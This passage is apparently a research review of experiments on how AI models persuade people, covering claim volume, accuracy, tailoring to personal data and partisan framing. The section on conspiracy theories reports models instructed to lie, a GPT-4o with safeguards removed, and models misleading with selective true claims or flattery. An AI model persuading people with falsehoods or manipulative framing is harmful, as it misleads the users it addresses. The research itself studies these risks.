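*Just the Facts* tested a version of the model told to keep its replies as short as possible while still being persuasive. This version wrote 588 words per conversation, compared with 1,226 for the ordinary version, and made 17.7 claims instead of 26.2. Belief fell by 13.8 points with the short version and 10.9 with the ordinary one. The interval for the difference runs from 1.5 points worse to 6.9 points better for the short version, so the ordinary version's additional claims probably added very little. Costello and colleagues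 suggest that finding the right counterevidence may matter more than the amount.

The other experiment comes from *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), the largest comparison of AI with skilled human persuaders. It covers 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. In the studies of political opinion, participants discussed one of ten British policies by text, without being told whether their partner was a person or a machine. All the models had the information prompt from the *Levers* experiments. The table gives each kind of persuader's average effect compared with a chat about a neutral topic.

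| Persuader | Persuasive effect (points) |
|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 |
| Elite competitive debaters | 8.3 |
| The same debaters after coaching | 9.7 |
| AI | about 13 |

The debaters, who included four world champions, chose the policies, were paid to research them for about eight hours, and competed for bonuses of up to £1,000. For the coaching, 43 of them spent another eight hours practicing against the AI that had beaten them and seeing what it would have written in their place, but they still trailed it by 4.1 points.

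Hackenburg and colleagues then made the AI write shorter messages and reply more slowly, like a human debater. Its average message fell from 294 words to 55, and its reply time rose from under a second to 92 seconds. It made about 12 fact-checkable claims per conversation, down from about 37, and its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. The estimated difference was 0.0 points, with an interval from −1.7 to 1.6.

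This fits the idea that AI persuades by supplying more information than a person can type. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the number of claims (on a logarithmic scale) accounted for 89 percent of the variation in average persuasive effect. When the researchers put the number of claims and the number of words in the same model, claims had the stronger association with persuasion, so length alone probably doesn't explain the result.

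But the tie with the coached debaters is hard to explain by the number of claims alone. Coaching led the debaters to make 1.6 more claims per conversation, a 54 percent increase from about 3 to between 4 and 5. The constrained AI made more than twice as many claims as the coached debaters but was no more persuasive. In the researchers' full analysis, humans were 1.4 points more persuasive than AI for the same number of claims, although the interval (−0.1 to 3.0) just includes zero. The debaters may have chosen better claims, or argued in ways that aren't reflected in the number of claims.

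Slowing the AI down changed more than the number of claims it made. People rated the constrained version's arguments as weaker and felt they had learned less from it, by about 12 points on each scale. They also enjoyed the conversation less and felt less understood, though these drops were about half as large. And a reader who waits a minute and a half for a short message has time to think of objections. Hackenburg and colleagues acknowledge that the AI's usual long, rapid messages may have left people less opportunity to do so. Some of the 4.2 points the AI lost may therefore be due to the extra time people had to think.

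Another large experiment casts doubt on whether asking models for more information always helps. In *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, Chen, Kalla and Le (2026) gave four models either the *Levers* information prompt or a plain instruction to persuade. Almost 13,000 Americans took part, and the topics were the minimum wage and college tuition for illegal immigrants. The information prompt made no overall difference. It seemed to help Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Grok 4 slightly, but GPT-4.1 did much worse with it, raising the share of people who took its side by 12.7 percentage points, compared with 17.1 with the plain prompt.

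Perhaps newer models already use so many facts that asking for more adds little. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) reports that a recent chatbot, given a persuasion prompt from the *Levers* study, made 2.01 claims per message, compared with an average of 0.70 in the *Levers* experiments. Diminishing returns would also explain why a third of the claims could be removed from the conspiracy conversations without making them less persuasive, but not why GPT-4.1 became less persuasive. Without claim counts for each prompt, it's hard to tell whether GPT-4.1 gave people more facts and persuaded them less, or didn't follow the instruction well.

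### Does it matter whether the claims are true?

In the *Levers* experiments, the conditions that made models more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate. Hackenburg and colleagues used a version of GPT-4o with web search to check the models' claims, and it rated 81 percent of them as accurate overall. For the March 2025 version of GPT-4o, it rated 62 percent of claims as accurate under the information prompt and 78 percent under the other prompts. That version was 3.5 points more persuasive than the August 2024 version, but its share of accurate claims was 12.5 percentage points lower.

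The falsehoods may not have been what persuaded people, because the information prompt also raised the number of claims from fewer than 10 to more than 25. At those accuracy rates, listeners heard about 16 accurate claims per conversation instead of 8 at most, and about 10 inaccurate ones instead of about 2. A model told to produce a great many facts may run out of accurate ones. David Rand, who co-wrote both the *Levers* and the election studies, says in Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters*: "It's not like lies are more compelling than truth."

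Hackenburg and colleagues tested this by telling one model, the largest version of Llama 3.1, to use fabricated information. Its persuasive effect was 0.7 points lower than with the ordinary information prompt, a difference that could be due to chance. The instruction raised the share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 percentage points, so the test is weak evidence about what would happen if the model lied freely. The researchers also found that, for a given total number of claims, more inaccurate claims were not associated with more persuasion.

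Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) ran a better test in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*. Across four experiments, 3,996 American participants each named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about. A model then argued for or against the theory, and in three of the experiments it was allowed to lie. Almost all of the theories were false, so if truth had a natural advantage, the models should have been more persuasive when arguing against them.

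The standard version of GPT-4o changed people's beliefs about as much when it promoted the theory as when it debunked it. Promotion raised belief by 11.9 points and debunking lowered it by 12.9, although about 23 percent of the promoting model's claims were clearly false, compared with 4.5 percent of the debunking model's. In a similar experiment with a version of GPT-4o that had its safeguards removed, people rated the promoting model's arguments as stronger and said it gave them more new information. Debunking produced more of the very large changes in that experiment, however, moving 16 percent of people by at least 40 points, compared with 7 percent for promotion.

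Costello and colleagues then told GPT-4o to use only accurate and truthful arguments. Debunking still lowered belief by 11.0 points, but promotion now raised it by only 4.6. Promotion had less effect partly because the model didn't promote the theory at all in about 15 percent of conversations. When it did, the effect was about 64 percent as large as without the instruction.

Lies weren't necessary, though. When the standard model could lie, even the most accurate quarter of the conversations in which it promoted a theory raised belief by 11.5 points. A model can mislead with true statements by choosing suggestive ones and leaving out the context. In the fourth experiment, 41 percent of Claude Opus 4.6's claims were false when it promoted a theory, compared with 82 percent of Grok 4's, yet the two raised belief by similar amounts (23.2 and 20.9 points). GPT-5.2 mostly refused to promote the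 theories and argued against them, so belief fell by 14.0 points.

People are also bad at noticing false claims in conversation. In Hackenburg and colleagues' comparison with expert humans, the share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate barely correlated (0.05) with the listener's sense that the persuader had lied or made things up. Listeners' feeling that they had learned a lot was linked as closely to inaccurate claims as to accurate ones.

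### Reasons, or a show of expertise

Making many claims may also persuade people by making the speaker sound like an expert. According to the elaboration likelihood model, an old theory in psychology, people who are motivated to think about a message judge the quality of its arguments, while distracted or uninterested people rely on shortcuts. *On the Adaptive Psychological Persuasion of Large Language Models* (2025) describes one such shortcut, in which the number of arguments creates an illusion of credibility even if the arguments are superficial.

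People's failure to notice falsehoods fits both explanations equally well. Suppose a model generates a false claim that a tariff would cost each household £900 a year, and the listener turns against the tariff because £900 is a lot of money. The listener was misled, but still responded to the content of the claim, even if they couldn't check it.

*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) provides better evidence that people rely on shortcuts. Participants answered questions about subjects such as physics and probability, then discussed some of them with a model. One model always argued for the right answer and another always for the wrong one. When participants didn't find out which answers were correct, the model that was always wrong persuaded them 48 percent of the time, compared with 38 percent for the model that was always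 right. Good reasons should be easier to find for a correct answer, so people who weigh reasons carefully should have favored correct answers more than these participants did. Flattery was the strategy most closely associated with successful persuasion, and people who enjoy thinking hard were the best at resisting.

In the same experiments, some participants saw only a hint giving the model's answer, with no conversation. Hints were substantially less persuasive than conversations, so trust in the source doesn't explain the whole effect. At least some of it depends on what the model says beyond its answer, though the way the model says it could also matter.

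People also don't seem to be deferring to AI as such. *Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects* describes an experiment in which AI-written policy messages moved opinions by 9.7 points on average. There was no significant difference between messages labeled as written by AI and the same messages labeled as written by a human, even though most people believed the labels. In the conspiracy experiments, people who trusted AI more did change their minds more, but the effect was still 10.7 points among people with fairly low trust. AI's reputation is therefore unlikely to explain the results. These findings don't rule out an impression of expertise that builds up during the conversation, which a human writer could also create.

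The best evidence that content matters comes from the instruction to be truthful. GPT-4o made about as many concrete, checkable claims per conversation with the instruction (12.0) as without it (12.6), but its ability to promote conspiracy theories fell by more than half. If listeners responded only to the number of claims, the effect should have stayed about the same. The comparison is imperfect because the counts are averages across promoting and debunking conversations, the two experiments recruited their participants separately, and a model told to be truthful may also sound less sure of itself. Still, such a large drop is hard to explain unless people respond to what the claims say.

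People's own explanations also suggest that facts persuade. In *Just the Facts*, participants who had become less confident in their conspiracy theory mostly credited the model's facts, evidence and logic, and far fewer mentioned its trustworthiness or expertise. But people often don't know why they changed their minds, and "it had good evidence" is a more flattering reason to give than "it sounded clever". The ratings of the model's messages were more mixed. Belief fell more when the messages contained more facts and rebuttals, but also when they cited more experts and credible sources. Such citations can support a claim, but they can also make the model seem well informed.

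Hackenburg and colleagues examined how long the effects lasted. Opinions formed with little thought tend to fade faster, so if AI persuades mainly by seeming expert, its effects should fade faster than those of human persuaders. When the researchers contacted people again 5 to 10 months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' from 7.3 points to 0.4. AI kept 14 percent of its effect and humans kept 5 percent, which is the opposite of what we would expect if AI persuaded mainly by seeming expert. However, both remaining effects are so small and uncertain that the shares could easily be equal, or even reversed.

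These results suggest that people respond to much of what the claims say, and that an impression of expertise probably adds something, though how much is unknown. Hackenburg and colleagues say their data can't distinguish between the two effects.

### What this means for effects beyond information

The explanations matter because they change what it means to say that an identity appeal adds little beyond information. If people weigh facts as reasons, then *b* is what it appears to be, and a debater with excellent evidence could still gain from an identity appeal, which offers something different in kind. (This applies to opinions. Information may matter less for actions, since Hackenburg and colleagues found that it did little to get people to sign petitions.)

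Making many claims may also persuade by raising the chance that one of them suits a particular listener, a possibility that Hackenburg and colleagues raise in their comparison with human experts. Someone who worries about fuel bills might ignore nineteen claims about a carbon tax and be persuaded by the twentieth, about rebates. A model that knew enough about this listener could start with the rebates and skip the rest. Knowing the listener's identity would then help the model choose its facts, but a researcher counting claims would attribute the gain to information.

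If facts work partly by making the speaker seem expert, they may substitute for an identity appeal, because belonging to the listener's group can also make a speaker seem trustworthy. A listener who already thinks the model is an expert may trust it little more after hearing that it shares their politics, which would make *d* negative. An experiment with a single speaker who cites many facts would then find that identity adds almost nothing. But if two speakers on opposite sides cite equally many facts, neither seems more expert, and the listener may decide based on which one seems to be on their side.

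## Does tailoring an argument to a person's identity make it more persuasive?

Giving a language model personal data about its listener makes it only slightly more persuasive. In the *Levers* experiments, the average gain was 0.43 points on a 100-point scale. A well-known experiment with GPT-4 initially reported a much larger gain, which is no longer statistically significant after a September 2026 correction to the analysis. Almost none of this research isolates the effect of appeals to the listener's group, because a model can also use personal data to choose relevant facts.

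Tailoring political messages to individuals, often called microtargeting, became notorious after the consulting firm Cambridge Analytica used Facebook data from 50 million voters to target ads in the 2016 US presidential election. Language models have made it cheap to write a separate message for every voter, which used to be impractical.

### When tailoring can help

Tailoring works only if different people respond best to different arguments. Suppose half of an audience owns homes and half rents. An argument about cost moves owners by 10 points and renters by 6, while an argument about fairness moves owners by 5 and renters by 8 (the numbers are invented). A campaign that has to send everyone the same message should choose cost, which moves people by 8 points on average. If it can send cost to owners and fairness to renters, the average rises to 9. In general:

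gain from tailoring = average effect when everyone gets their own best argument − average effect of the best single argument

The gain from tailoring here is 1 point. If the fairness argument moved renters by only 5 points, the cost argument would be best for both groups, and tailoring would add nothing no matter how much the campaign knew about people.

If the campaign mixes up the two groups completely, the average effect falls to 5.5 points, below the 8 points it could have had by sending everyone the same message. It has to classify at least 71 percent of people correctly to match that 8-point effect.

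Hackenburg and colleagues interpret the small gain in the *Levers* experiments as support for theories in which people mostly respond to the same message in similar ways.

### Three ways to give a model personal data

The simplest way to tailor an argument is to put data about the listener in the model's prompt. In Study 1 of the *Levers* experiments, the prompt for tailored conversations included the listener's initial rating of the policy and their written explanation of it.

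Study 2 also used fine-tuning, which trains a model further on selected examples. The examples were about 9,000 of the most persuasive conversations from Study 1. Roughly half of them included personal data, so the model could learn how successful persuaders had used it. The researchers also expanded the listener's profile, which now included age, gender, education, ideology, party, political knowledge, trust in AI, confidence in the initial opinion, and the issue's importance to the listener.

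The last method, used in Studies 2 and 3, was to give the profile to a reward model. At each turn, the persuading model drafted at least 12 replies, and the reward model picked the one it predicted would change the listener's opinion most. The researchers randomized whether the reward model received the profile.

Across all methods and studies, tailored conversations were 0.43 points more persuasive than untailored ones (95 percent interval 0.22 to 0.64). Untailored conversations moved opinions by 8.5 points, so tailoring made conversations about 5 percent more persuasive. For comparison, the information prompt was 27 percent more persuasive than the basic one.

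The table shows the gain in each part of the experiments. "Open" refers to open models that the researchers trained for conversation themselves.

| Study | Models | Extra persuasion training | Gain from tailoring (points) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, first conversation | Open | None | 0.06 | −0.54 to 0.66 |
| 1, first conversation | Trained by their developers | None | −0.06 | −0.77 to 0.65 |
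| 1, second conversation | GPT-4o | None | 0.62 | 0.23 to 1.01 |
| 2 | Open | None | 0.25 | −0.43 to 0.93 |
| 2 | Open | Fine-tuning | 0.02 | −0.81 to 0.85 |
| 2 | Open | Reward model | 0.89 | 0.02 to 1.77 |
| 2 | Open | Fine-tuning and reward model | 0.94 | 0.06 to 1.81 |
| 2 | Commercial | None | −0.20 | −1.55 to 1.16 |
| 2 | Commercial | Reward model | 0.78 | −0.60 to 2.17 |
| 3 | Commercial | None | 0.77 | 0.12 to 1.42 |
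| 3 | Commercial | Reward model | 0.35 | −0.32 to 1.01 |

None of the estimates exceeds 1 point, although several of the intervals do.

In Study 2, tailoring seems to have worked better when a reward model chose the replies. For open models, tailoring added 0.25 points without any persuasion training and about 0.9 with a reward model. But in Study 3, the gain was larger without the reward model (0.77 points) than with it (0.35). Perhaps the newer commercial models were already good at using the data, so the reward model helped little.

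Chance is a simpler explanation. If tailoring had the same true effect in all eleven rows, random variation would still produce about as much spread as the table shows. Cochran's Q, a standard measure of this spread, is 10.0, and chance alone would give about 10. Averaged over Studies 2 and 3, the reward model increased the gain from tailoring by about 0.3 points, with an interval from −0.3 to 0.9. Both calculations use the published estimates but don't appear in the paper. The table is therefore weak evidence that better training will make tailoring more powerful.

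The most precise estimate in the table is 0.62 points for GPT-4o in Study 1, which received only the listener's opinion and reasons, not their party or age. Models in Study 3 that received the longer profile gained about as much. The models also differed, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the longer profile, but there is no sign that including a listener's party helped much.

### Tailoring a single message

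Two sets of experiments found no advantage from tailoring single messages. Tailoring might have been expected to matter more there than in a conversation, because a profile is all the model has to go on. In a conversation, even an untailored model can learn what the listener cares about.

In May 2024, Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025), in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, ran two preregistered experiments, one with 1,862 Americans on immigration and one with 1,819 on teachers' political views in the classroom. GPT-4 tried to change their opinions in one of four ways:

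- a generic message
- a message tailored to the person's demographics, religion, occupation, party and ideology
- a six-turn conversation in which GPT-4 argued its case
- a six-turn "motivational interview", a counseling technique that helps people find their own reasons to change

The researchers expected the persuasive effects to increase in that order. Instead, the generic message, the tailored message and the argumentative conversation all did about equally well. Most effects were between 2.5 and 4 points, and the motivational interview was often the weakest. GPT-4 also had the personal data in both kinds of conversation, so even tailoring and interaction together didn't clearly beat a generic message.

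Argyle and colleagues estimate that they could reliably detect differences of about 1.5 to 2 points. That is enough to rule out the large gains that some theories of persuasion predict, but a gain of 0.43 points would have been too small to detect reliably.

Their design also limited what tailoring could do. They told GPT-4 not to mention the person's characteristics, which excluded open identity appeals such as "as a fellow Christian". GPT-4o's summaries of each message's main argument were very similar for tailored and generic messages. The researchers wanted this similarity so that differences in the arguments wouldn't distort the comparison. But it means they mostly tested whether a tailored presentation of roughly the same case is more persuasive, not whether each person would respond better to a different case.

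Hackenburg and Margetts (2024) also found no advantage from tailoring in an earlier experiment, described in *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models*. GPT-4's tailored messages moved opinions by an average of 4.83 points across four issues, compared with 6.20 for its generic messages, a difference that could be due to chance. On two of the issues, sanctions on China and support for NATO, the generic messages did significantly better.

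The experiment also included messages tailored to the wrong characteristics, as if a young Democrat had received a message meant for an older Republican. These moved opinions by 3.12 points. On NATO, wrongly tailored messages moved opinions by 0.96 points, correctly tailored ones by 5.62 and generic ones by 8.37. So a mismatch can weaken a message, but even correctly tailored messages did not persuade more than generic ones.

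Hackenburg and Margetts suggest that GPT-4 may lack accurate information about what particular groups believe, or may write stereotyped messages that treat all Democrats, for example, as the same. Each additional personal characteristic given to the model was associated with a gain of 0.13 points in persuasion, which was not significantly different from zero.

An earlier study by Tappin and colleagues did find an advantage for microtargeting, though only on some issues. That study pretested its messages and used machine learning to match them to people, so its targeting relied on evidence of how people had responded, whereas GPT-4 tailored its messages without such evidence.

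Teeny and Matz warned against treating the null result as conclusive, and Hackenburg and Margetts agreed in *Reply to Teeny and Matz* (2024). They had tested one model with one way of prompting it, and they thought later experiments might find an advantage for tailored arguments.

### The GPT-4 debates and their correction

The best-known evidence for tailoring comes from Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2025), in *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*. They recruited 900 Americans for ten-minute online debates on questions such as whether students should have to wear school uniforms. Each participant argued a randomly assigned side against either GPT-4 or another person. Both sides made an opening argument, a rebuttal and a conclusion. Participants rated their agreement with the debate proposition from 1 to 5 before and after the debate.

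In half the conditions, the opponent was given the participant's gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment status and political affiliation. The researchers told GPT-4 to use this information to make its arguments more convincing.

GPT-4 with personal data about participants was more persuasive than a human opponent without it. The odds that participants would agree more with their opponent afterward were 81.2 percent higher (95 percent interval 26.0 to 160.7). When GPT-4 didn't have the data, those odds were 21.9 percent higher than with a human, a difference that could be due to chance. Human opponents who received the data did no better than those who didn't, perhaps because they had only a few minutes to work out how to use it.

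GPT-4 was significantly more persuasive than humans only when it had personal data, but this doesn't show that the data made it more persuasive. One version can reach statistical significance while the other falls just short, even when the difference between them is small or uncertain. The right test compares GPT-4 with the data directly to GPT-4 without it.

The original article reported that this comparison was significant, with a *P* value of 0.04. Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues explain in *Author Correction* (2026) that they had made a calculation error and that the correct value is 0.07. Tailoring increased the odds of greater agreement by 48.7 percent, but the interval runs from −2.9 to 127.6 percent. If half of the people who debated ordinary GPT-4 ended up agreeing with it, this increase would raise that share to about 60 percent, with an interval from 49 to 69 percent.

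Salvi and colleagues now say that this comparison can't conclusively establish that tailoring gives GPT-4 an advantage. But the best estimate of the advantage is still large, and a *P* value of 0.07 is little evidence that tailoring has no effect. Each version of GPT-4 took part in only 150 debates, too few to measure the difference well.

In the transcripts, GPT-4's style changed little when it had personal data about its opponent. It relied heavily on logic and facts either way, while human debaters appealed more to similarity and told more stories. Salvi and colleagues therefore suspect that any advantage came from which issues GPT-4 raised, not from its style. In the debate on school uniforms, for example, it might raise the cost of clothes with an unemployed parent and discipline with a retired teacher.

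### Psychological matching and newer experiments

Some researchers have tailored messages to personality instead of demographics. *The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale* (Matz and colleagues, 2024) covered messages about health and other subjects matched to people's psychological profiles. Argyle and colleagues cite it as finding significant benefits. *The persuasive effects of political microtargeting* (Simchon, Edwards and Lewandowsky, 2024) tested the same idea on political ads in four studies. People judged the ads that matched their personality to be more persuasive than generic ones, according to *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (Noels, Rogiers and colleagues, 2024).

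Political ads tailored to a person's personality seem to keep a persuasive advantage even when a pop-up warns people that they are being targeted. Carrella, Simchon and colleagues (2025) tested such warnings in three studies, reported in *Warning people that they are being microtargeted fails to eliminate persuasive advantage*.

But rating an ad as persuasive is different from being persuaded by it. *Sensed but Not Told* (2026) describes experiments in which a chatbot's emotional language and personality affected people's trust and empathy but didn't consistently change their donations. A message that suits someone's personality could likewise be pleasant to read without changing their opinion.

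Experiments from 2026 also produced mixed results. *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?* (2026) compared personalized, generic and falsely personalized appeals for donations. Falsely personalized appeals consistently did worst. Correctly personalized appeals raised more money than generic ones in the second study, but not in the first. The researchers think this is because the message writers in the second study addressed their own demographic group, while those in the first had to address several.

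In *Contextualized Counterspeech Can Be More Persuasive Than Generic Counterspeech*, Cima, Miaschi and colleagues (2026) had a small Llama model write replies to toxic Reddit comments. Of the 36 versions they tested, some that used the preceding conversation and the user's past comments produced replies that people rated as more persuasive than generic ones, but several other kinds of tailoring made the replies worse. They also cite a field experiment in which tailored replies could increase toxicity, while a generic warning reduced later hateful posts.

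There are too few comparable studies for a meta-analysis to help settle this dispute. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) combined seven studies that compared models with human persuaders. Only one of them, the GPT-4 debate experiment, used personalization.

### Why the results differ

Sample size probably explains much of the disagreement. Judging by the precision of the *Levers* experiments, a study would need roughly 45,000 conversations to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a gain of 0.43 points. Argyle and colleagues compared the tailored message with the generic one using about 630 people in each experiment, and Salvi and colleagues used 300 debates for their comparison. Estimates from samples this small will often be far too high or too low, and only the high ones will look like clear evidence that tailoring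 works.

The results may be consistent with each other. If people's answers have a standard deviation of about 20 points, a gain of 0.43 points corresponds to about 4 percent higher odds. That increase is well within the interval from the GPT-4 debates, and Argyle and colleagues couldn't have detected it.

The strength of the generic argument may matter too. In the debates, GPT-4 could write only one or two sentences at each stage, so choosing the right point was important. Its generic arguments also left plenty of room for improvement, since people who debated the untailored version tended to move toward the side they had been assigned to argue. A model in the *Levers* experiments had space for many claims, and some would probably suit the listener by chance.

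The *Levers* results don't show that tailoring helps weak persuaders most. The open models in Study 1 were less persuasive on average than GPT-4o, but they gained almost nothing from the data. They may also have been worse at using it.

Another difference is how much an untailored model can learn from what the listener writes. People explain their own views in a normal conversation, but in the debates they argued an assigned side, so their messages revealed less about what they thought and the profile was more useful. This can't be the whole explanation, because tailoring had no detectable benefit when people read a single message, even though they reveal nothing to the model in that setting.

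The kind of personal data a model is given could also affect how persuasive it is. A person's stated reasons show which objection to answer. Their age or party is only a rough guide, and a personality profile may be more useful for choosing a tone than for predicting their views on the issue. No experiment here has compared these kinds of data while keeping the model, issues and measure of opinion the same, so it's hard to say which works best.

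### Relevant facts or group membership?

A model arguing for a higher minimum wage to a café owner who votes Republican could discuss what happened to café prices where the minimum wage rose, or it could say, "Plenty of Republicans like us support this." Both tailor the argument to the owner, but only the second is an identity appeal. Estimates of the effect of tailoring usually combine the two.

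The *Levers* estimate for GPT-4o in Study 1 probably mostly reflects the effect of relevance. The model had the listener's reasons but not their party, so it could appeal to a political group only if the listener had volunteered or hinted at one. In the later studies, models or reward models could see the party but had no instructions on how to use it. If the models rarely mentioned it, the small gain is only weak evidence of how persuasive such a mention would be.

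The other experiments provide even less evidence about group membership. Argyle and colleagues prohibited open references to the listener's characteristics. Salvi and colleagues allowed them, but found no sign that personal data changed GPT-4's language or persuasive strategies. The donation study comes closer, because some writers belonged to the group they were addressing. But these writers might have done better because they knew what their group cares about, not because readers recognized them as fellow members.

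A version of the two-by-two test could separately randomize whether the model knows the listener's reasons and whether it openly appeals to the listener's party. It could also have some models name the wrong party. If naming the right party worked no better than naming none, and naming the wrong one backfired, party appeals would mainly be a risk for the persuader.

A simpler first step would be to count how often models given a listener's profile mention the person's party in existing transcripts. If the *Levers* models did so in only one conversation in fifty, a 5-point effect in those conversations would add 0.1 points to the average.

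## Does it matter which political group the AI seems to belong to?

People resist a language model more when they are told that it leans toward the opposing party. Nobody has reliably shown that it persuades them more when it seems to share their own politics. But the two possibilities have not been tested equally well, because the experiment on opposing-party bias told participants about the bias, while the main experiment on sounding like the listener's own party did not tell them the model's party.

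### A partisan voice without a party label

Hackenburg and colleagues tested whether GPT-4 persuades people better when it writes as a member of their own party. They ran the experiment in late 2023 with 4,955 American Democrats and Republicans. A control group read nothing, and everyone else read one message on each of three polarized issues: vaccine mandates, whether US elections are rigged, and deporting illegal immigrants. GPT-4 wrote some of the messages as a "partisan American Democrat", some as a "partisan American Republican" and some without a role. Political consultants wrote the rest.

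GPT-4 had to argue its assigned position even when the party it was imitating opposed that position. For example, when imitating Democrats, it sometimes had to argue that elections are rigged, using arguments that a Democrat might find convincing. A message counted as matched if GPT-4 was imitating the reader's party, and mismatched if it was imitating the other one.

Matching made no significant difference overall. When messages argued for a statement, such as "elections are rigged", matched ones were 1.71 points more persuasive than mismatched ones (*P* = 0.11). When they argued against it, matched ones were 0.58 points more persuasive (*P* = 0.60). (The researchers report the second figure as −0.58 because they measured support for the statement, which a message against it should lower.)

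The table shows the results for each position. Positive numbers mean the matched message was more persuasive, and asterisks mark differences that remain significant after correction for multiple tests.

| Position argued | Matched compared with mismatched (points) | Matched compared with no role (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Elections are rigged | +4.26* | +2.55 |
| Elections are not rigged | −0.55 | −2.44 |
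| Deportations are a good solution | +1.21 | +1.48 |
| Deportations are not a good solution | −1.41 | −1.06 |
| Vaccine mandates are a good response | −0.34 | −0.34 |
| Vaccine mandates are not a good response | +3.69* | −0.33 |

Averaged over all six positions, matched messages were 1.1 points more persuasive than mismatched ones (95 percent interval about −0.4 to 2.7) and 0.0 points more persuasive than messages with no role (about −1.5 to 1.5). The paper does not report these figures. The averages are calculated from its published results, and the intervals from its *P* values. They suggest that if party voice mattered at all, it was mostly because a mismatched voice made messages less persuasive.

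For example, among the messages against vaccine mandates, the matched version beat the mismatched one by 3.69 points but was no better than the version with no role, so the whole gap came from the mismatched version doing badly. On rigged elections, the matched version also beat the version with no role by 2.55 points, but that lead was not statistically significant after correcting for multiple tests.

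Matching helped significantly only on positions associated with the political right. The matched group included Democrats who read a Democratic-sounding case for a right-wing position, so this result doesn't by itself show that Republicans respond better to their own side. In a supplementary analysis, Hackenburg and colleagues found that role-playing GPT-4 was highly effective at persuading Democrats of positions they would normally oppose. Some of the benefit may therefore have come from moral reframing, which can work even if the reader doesn't recognize the speaker as a fellow Democrat.

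Role-play also seems to explain little of GPT-4's advantage over the consultants. Matched messages were 4.24 points more persuasive than the consultants' messages when arguing for a statement and 1.08 points more persuasive when arguing against it, though the second difference could be due to chance. Messages with no role were also more persuasive than the consultants', by 3.01 and 2.35 points.

### Why the null result is limited

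The researchers banned overt party cues because earlier work had found them persuasive. GPT-4 couldn't write "as a Republican", or even refer openly to liberals or conservatives.

Readers identified the intended party only 46 percent of the time, perhaps partly because of the position each message argued for. A message against vaccine mandates sounds Republican to most Americans, even if GPT-4 wrote it as a Democrat would. A Democratic reader may therefore have thought it came from an opponent when the researchers meant it to come from an ally.

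If only readers who recognized the party responded to it, the average would understate the effect on them. The advantages of 1.71 and 0.58 points would correspond to about 3.7 and 1.3 points among the 46 percent. These estimates are rough because some of those readers were probably guessing, and readers outside that group may have responded to the wording without recognizing the party.

Hackenburg and colleagues suggest two other reasons why role-play didn't help. GPT-4 may have lacked accurate information about what each party's supporters believe, or its training may have led it to reduce a varied group to a stereotype. A caricature of a Republican, for example, may put Republican readers off. Both problems might be smaller in newer models, and a real influence campaign could test many versions of a message and keep the best.

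The researchers acknowledge that such a campaign could also use overt party signals, so their estimates may understate what it could achieve. They found that GPT-4 gained little advantage in 2023 from imitating a party without labeling itself as a member.

### A warning that the AI favors the other party

DiGiuseppe and Robison instead left the model's instructions alone and changed what people believed about its politics. Between December 2025 and January 2026, 2,144 Americans each had a three-round conversation with GPT-4.1 about an economic misconception they held, such as the idea that tax cuts pay for themselves. Before the conversation, the researchers randomly assigned each person to one of four groups.

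| Group | What people read first | Loss of persuasion compared with no information (0–4 scale) |
|---|---|---|
| No information | A waiting screen | – |
| Undirected bias | AI models may have some biases, which their developers try to reduce | 0.03 |
| Light warning | ChatGPT's training data leans toward the other party's side | 0.27 |
| Strong warning | The same, plus the political donations and statements of Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, and a photo of him with a politician from the other party | 0.34 |

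Without a warning, the conversation lowered agreement with the misconception by 1.20 points on average. The strong warning reduced this effect by 28 percent (95 percent interval 16 to 40) and the light warning reduced it by 23 percent (9 to 35). Among people who got no warning, 34.4 percent completely reversed their view, meaning they no longer agreed with the misconception at all or switched to the opposing statement, compared with 22.1 percent of those who got the strong warning.

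The direction of the supposed bias seems to matter. People who read about undirected bias were persuaded about as much as people who received no information, which suggests that mentioning bias is not enough to make people more cautious. Both party warnings reduced persuasion significantly compared with the undirected warning.

That comparison isn't perfect, because the undirected text was much more reassuring than the warnings. It described diverse training data and developers' efforts to make responses balanced, while the strong warning said that skewed data causes skewed answers. Part of the difference could come from how severe the warnings were. A closer comparison would use equally severe warnings about a bias unrelated to party, such as a bias toward American sources.

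In every group, the researchers told GPT-4.1 to argue for the consensus view among economists, choose its own arguments and tone, and never make up evidence. The warnings therefore can't have worked by changing the model's instructions. This is an important advantage over experiments that tell a model to appeal to identity, because that instruction may also reduce the number of facts the model gives.

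The conversations could still have diverged once people started replying. A skeptical person raises more objections, and the model then has to use its replies to answer them. DiGiuseppe and Robison didn't report how many factual claims the model made in each group, so the groups may have received different information even though the model's instructions were held constant.

### Did people stop listening or argue back?

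To find out how the warnings worked, DiGiuseppe and Robison had a language model compare pairs of transcripts and decide which participant was more argumentative, then repeated this for dismissiveness. The model compared each transcript with others about 30 times on each measure, which gave every participant a score.

By these scores, people who saw the strong warning were more argumentative, but there was little sign that they were more dismissive. DiGiuseppe and Robison think this best fits motivated reasoning, in which people look for counterarguments to protect views tied to their party.

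Other results fit this explanation less well. The warnings reduced persuasion about equally among strong and weak partisans, and among people with more and less hostility toward the other party. They also worked whether or not the person's misconception matched their party's position. For instance, the warning still seemed to make Republicans who support rent control harder to persuade, even though they weren't defending their party's position.

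These comparisons involve smaller groups, so they could miss moderate differences. But they leave open the simpler explanation that people argue back against any source they have reason to distrust. The 28 percent drop is therefore ambiguous evidence about identity, but much stronger evidence that a label can weaken a factual argument.

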